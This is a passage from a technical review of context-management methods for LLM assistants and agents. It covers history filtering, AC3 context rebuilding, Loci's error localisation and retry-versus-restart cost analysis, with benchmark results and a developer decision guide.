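
With GPT-5.2, the filter preserved over 99% of the performance of always keeping the history while using 87% as many tokens. It reduced token use modestly but did not improve quality, so this result is poor evidence that filtering stops the model from repeating errors. The filter also keeps or drops the entire history, so if the user asks for a change to a faulty program, the model gets either the whole program, including the fault, or none of it.

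### Rebuilding the task from the user's messages

AC3, the method in *Agentic Context Management*, is meant to remove errors from a conversation and keep what the next reply needs. Before the assistant answers, a separate model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and any system instructions and describes what the user wants. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with this description and lists what was right and wrong. The software can add this analysis to the conversation, have a model rewrite the conversation, or replace it with the description and the work judged correct.

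Replacing the history with a rebuilt context worked well on split tasks. On 107 database tasks, accuracy was 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% when the software only omitted the assistant's turns, and 75.7% with the rebuilt context. On 100 programming tasks, rebuilding raised accuracy from 83% to 92%. The mathematics results are less convincing, because 47% of the analyser's descriptions contained the answer. On the other mathematics problems, accuracy was slightly lower with the rebuilt context than with the full history.

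The analyser has to write its description without seeing the assistant's answers. When it could see them, accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% the assistant scored with no analyser. Telling the analyser to rely only on the user's requirements didn't fix this. These were single runs on small sets of problems, but programming and database tasks showed the same pattern. If developers ask a second model to check a conversation, the earlier answers will probably influence that model too.

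AC3 is much better at discarding passages than at keeping useful ones. In one test, the researchers removed individual passages that the assistant had written and measured how its final answer changed. Most passages made little difference, and a minority caused most of the harm. Selective editing would have removed only that minority, but replacement kept just 5 of 66 passages and none of the useful ones.

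This explains AC3's results in a customer-service test where the agent looks up information with software tools. Omitting the assistant's turns scores 0% there because it also removes the lookup results. Rebuilding kept enough information to avoid this failure, but even the most cautious version scored 7 to 12 points lower than keeping the full history. The differences weren't statistically significant, but no version scored higher than the full history.

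### Finding the faulty turn

If a few turns cause most of the harm, finding them would let the software keep the rest. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for conversations where the assistant tries to identify which of a known set of options the user wants. Each exchange rules out some options. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci calculates which exchange the assistant most likely misunderstood.

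Suppose a user wants an evening flight, but the assistant has recorded the requirements as "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under 200 dollars". The user rejects the assistant's proposal, and three other flights remain. Flights A and B are direct, cost under 200 dollars and leave in the evening, so they conflict only with the recorded time. Flight C leaves at noon but has a stop and costs 300 dollars, so it conflicts with the other two requirements.

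If each record has a 90% chance of being right, A and B each get a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and C gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. (This takes the error weight in Loci's formula as 1 and assumes that all the flights were equally likely at first.) Dividing by the total of 0.171 gives probabilities of about 47%, 47% and 5%. The suspicion attached to a record is the total probability of the flights it excludes:

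$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability of option $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if record $i$ allows that option and 0 if it excludes it. The time gets a score of about 95% and the other two records about 5% each. Loci deletes a record whose score is above a high threshold, asks the user to confirm one with a middling score, and otherwise leaves the records alone.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B both asked the questions and played the user. After a wrong guess, Loci took an average of 8.1 more exchanges to reach the right answer, compared with 41.8 when the assistant started over. Recovery took longer when Llama tried to identify its own misunderstandings than with Loci, even when both had to confirm each suspected error. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model, but the result fits the AC3 finding that a model reading a flawed conversation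 is poorly placed to judge it.

Restarting took so many exchanges because the assistant lost all the answers it had collected. Keeping the user's messages wouldn't have helped much, because the assistant can't interpret a "yes" without the question. When the conversation was about booking hotels and similar services, and each question recovered a specific requirement, Loci needed 2.6 exchanges and restarting needed 3.2.

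Loci requires every option to be known in advance and relies on the user's goal staying the same, so it suits a booking system much better than an open-ended discussion. It also repairs the assistant's record of the user's requirements, not the text of earlier answers, so it doesn't directly help with a request to fix the third line of a program.

### Restarting an agent's task

When an agent fails partway through a task, it can try again with the failure in its context or start with a clean context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this choice with two error rates per step, one for a clean context and a higher one for a context that contains the failure. If a task has 20 steps and the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, the chance of success falls from $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, to $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

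The model is built on the assumption that failures make later attempts worse, so it isn't evidence that they do. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), though, 31% of a small agent's failed actions exactly repeated actions that had already failed in the same run, and telling the agent not to repeat itself didn't reduce the repetition.

Deleting only the failed action does not solve the problem, because it restores the exact context that led to the failure. An agent that always picks the most probable token would make the same mistake again. *Feedback That Backfires* concludes that the new context must differ from the original in some way besides containing the failed action. For example, a developer could add a hint or a relevant fact.

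Restarting also discards what the agent has learned. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) points out that repeatedly clearing the context amounts to a series of fresh attempts, which can help when old material blocks a solution. But clearing the context rules out solutions that need evidence from several parts of the task. An agent that has searched ten files would have to search them again unless it had saved its findings.

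Starting with a fresh context doesn't always improve results either. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compared agents with and without a fresh context, over 20 attempts each, with the same limit of 60 model calls. The fresh context changed how the agents failed and increased cost and time, but it didn't improve their success rate. With so few attempts, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

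### Choosing between revising, restarting and retraining

The three choices have different costs:

| Choice | Cost each time | Cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Revise with the history in place | Reading the history and writing another answer | None |
| Restart with a clean context | A fresh answer, plus repeating any lost work and questions; AC3 also needs extra model calls | Software to edit the context |
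| Retrain | None beyond the usual answer | Access to the model's parameters, about 500 to 6,000 suitable conversations, computing time and new tests |

When a checker reports failures, simple arithmetic can decide between revising and restarting. If every attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, the average cost of reaching a success is $c/s$. Restarting is therefore cheaper when

$$\frac{c_{\text{restart}}}{c_{\text{revise}}} < \frac{s_{\text{restart}}}{s_{\text{revise}}}$$

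In the 20-step example, the right side is 0.67 / 0.36, or about 1.9, so a restart is worthwhile if it uses less than 1.9 times as much compute as a retry that keeps the history. The developer has to measure both success rates on tasks that the agent has already failed, since these are harder than average. Without a checker, revising can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so the developer has to count the breakage rate against it.

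A developer could choose as follows:

1. Collect conversations in which the model gave a wrong answer. From the same point in each, run several revisions with the full history and several fresh attempts with all the facts in one prompt.
2. If the fresh attempts fail about as often as the revisions, don't restart or train the model to resist its earlier turns. The model probably can't solve these problems unaided, and it needs a test result, a source, a better method or help from a stronger model.
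3. If the fresh attempts do better and the user's messages contain the whole task, restart from those messages. This is the cheapest remedy to try.
4. If the fresh attempts do better but users often refer to earlier output, keep the program, draft or tool result they refer to. Restate the requirements from the user's messages and leave out the rest of the model's earlier reasoning. If one recorded requirement looks doubtful, ask the user about it when a wrong guess would cost more than the question.
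5. Consider retraining if the problem is common and context editing keeps removing things the model needs. Train on conversations where the full prompt does better than the history. Then test the model on useful histories and unfounded objections as well as on bad histories, and compare it with the untrained model after a restart.
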